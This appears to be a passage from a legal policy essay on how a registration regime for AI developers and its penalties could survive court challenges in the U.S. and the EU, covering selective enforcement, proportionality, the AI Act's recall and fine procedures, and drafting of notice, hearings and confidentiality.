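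A state that refuses contracts to every unregistered developer has a much stronger case than the Pentagon had in California. It can show that the developer failed to register and that it treated other unregistered companies the same way. It would lose that advantage if it enforced the rule selectively. Suppose two developers fail to register and officials exclude only the one whose chief executive has criticised the governor. Failure to register would be a lawful reason to exclude that company, but officials would struggle to prove that they would have excluded it without the criticism. The D.C. Circuit's ruling would be weak support for selective enforcement, because it concerned military security and may not survive a rehearing.

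### Proportionality in Europe

European courts would ask more directly than American courts whether the penalty is too severe. Under the principle of proportionality, an EU measure must suit its purpose, go no further than necessary and impose no burden out of proportion to its aim. Excluding a developer from the whole market over an outdated telephone number would be hard to defend, because a warning or a small fine would probably work. When American courts review ordinary business regulation, they seldom ask whether a milder measure would have worked.

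The AI Act lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model only where necessary and appropriate. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, which can offer commitments instead. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A provider that is merely late in notifying the Commission about a model would have a strong argument against a recall if the model appeared safe.

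European law also distinguishes between giving information to officials and publishing it. In 2022 the Court of Justice struck down a rule that opened registers of companies' beneficial owners to the general public, because it interfered too much with the owners' privacy. Authorities could still use the registers. A European register of AI developers could therefore collect the names of individual shareholders but would need a good reason to publish them.

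### Drafting the penalty

The penalty is also easier to defend in court if it withholds only benefits closely related to AI development, especially if legislators record why each benefit depends on registration. Their reasons matter because courts look for evidence that the government wanted to punish. In 1984 the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed a few angry speeches in Congress as isolated remarks, but Judge Lin gave great weight to what Trump and Hegseth had written. Officials who announce an exclusion should therefore mention only the missing filing.

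The law should require the office to tell all of a developer's listed contacts what is missing and give the developer 30 days to file it or object. A hearing would only need to decide whether the law covers the company and whether its entry is current. If the dispute is about compute, an independent reviewer could examine the records in confidence. The developer should keep the benefit until the decision, unless officials can show an emergency beyond the missing filing.

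The penalty should end as soon as the developer submits a complete form. Confirming registration with an automatic receipt would be safer than requiring an official's approval, which could turn registration into a licence. Any sanction for registering late should be a modest fine with its own hearing, not a fixed period of exclusion.

Technical facts belong in a separate, confidential part of the register, with penalties for officials who leak them. The law should also state that if a court strikes down one part, the rest stays in force. A developer that won a case about its training data would still have to give its name, address and contacts.
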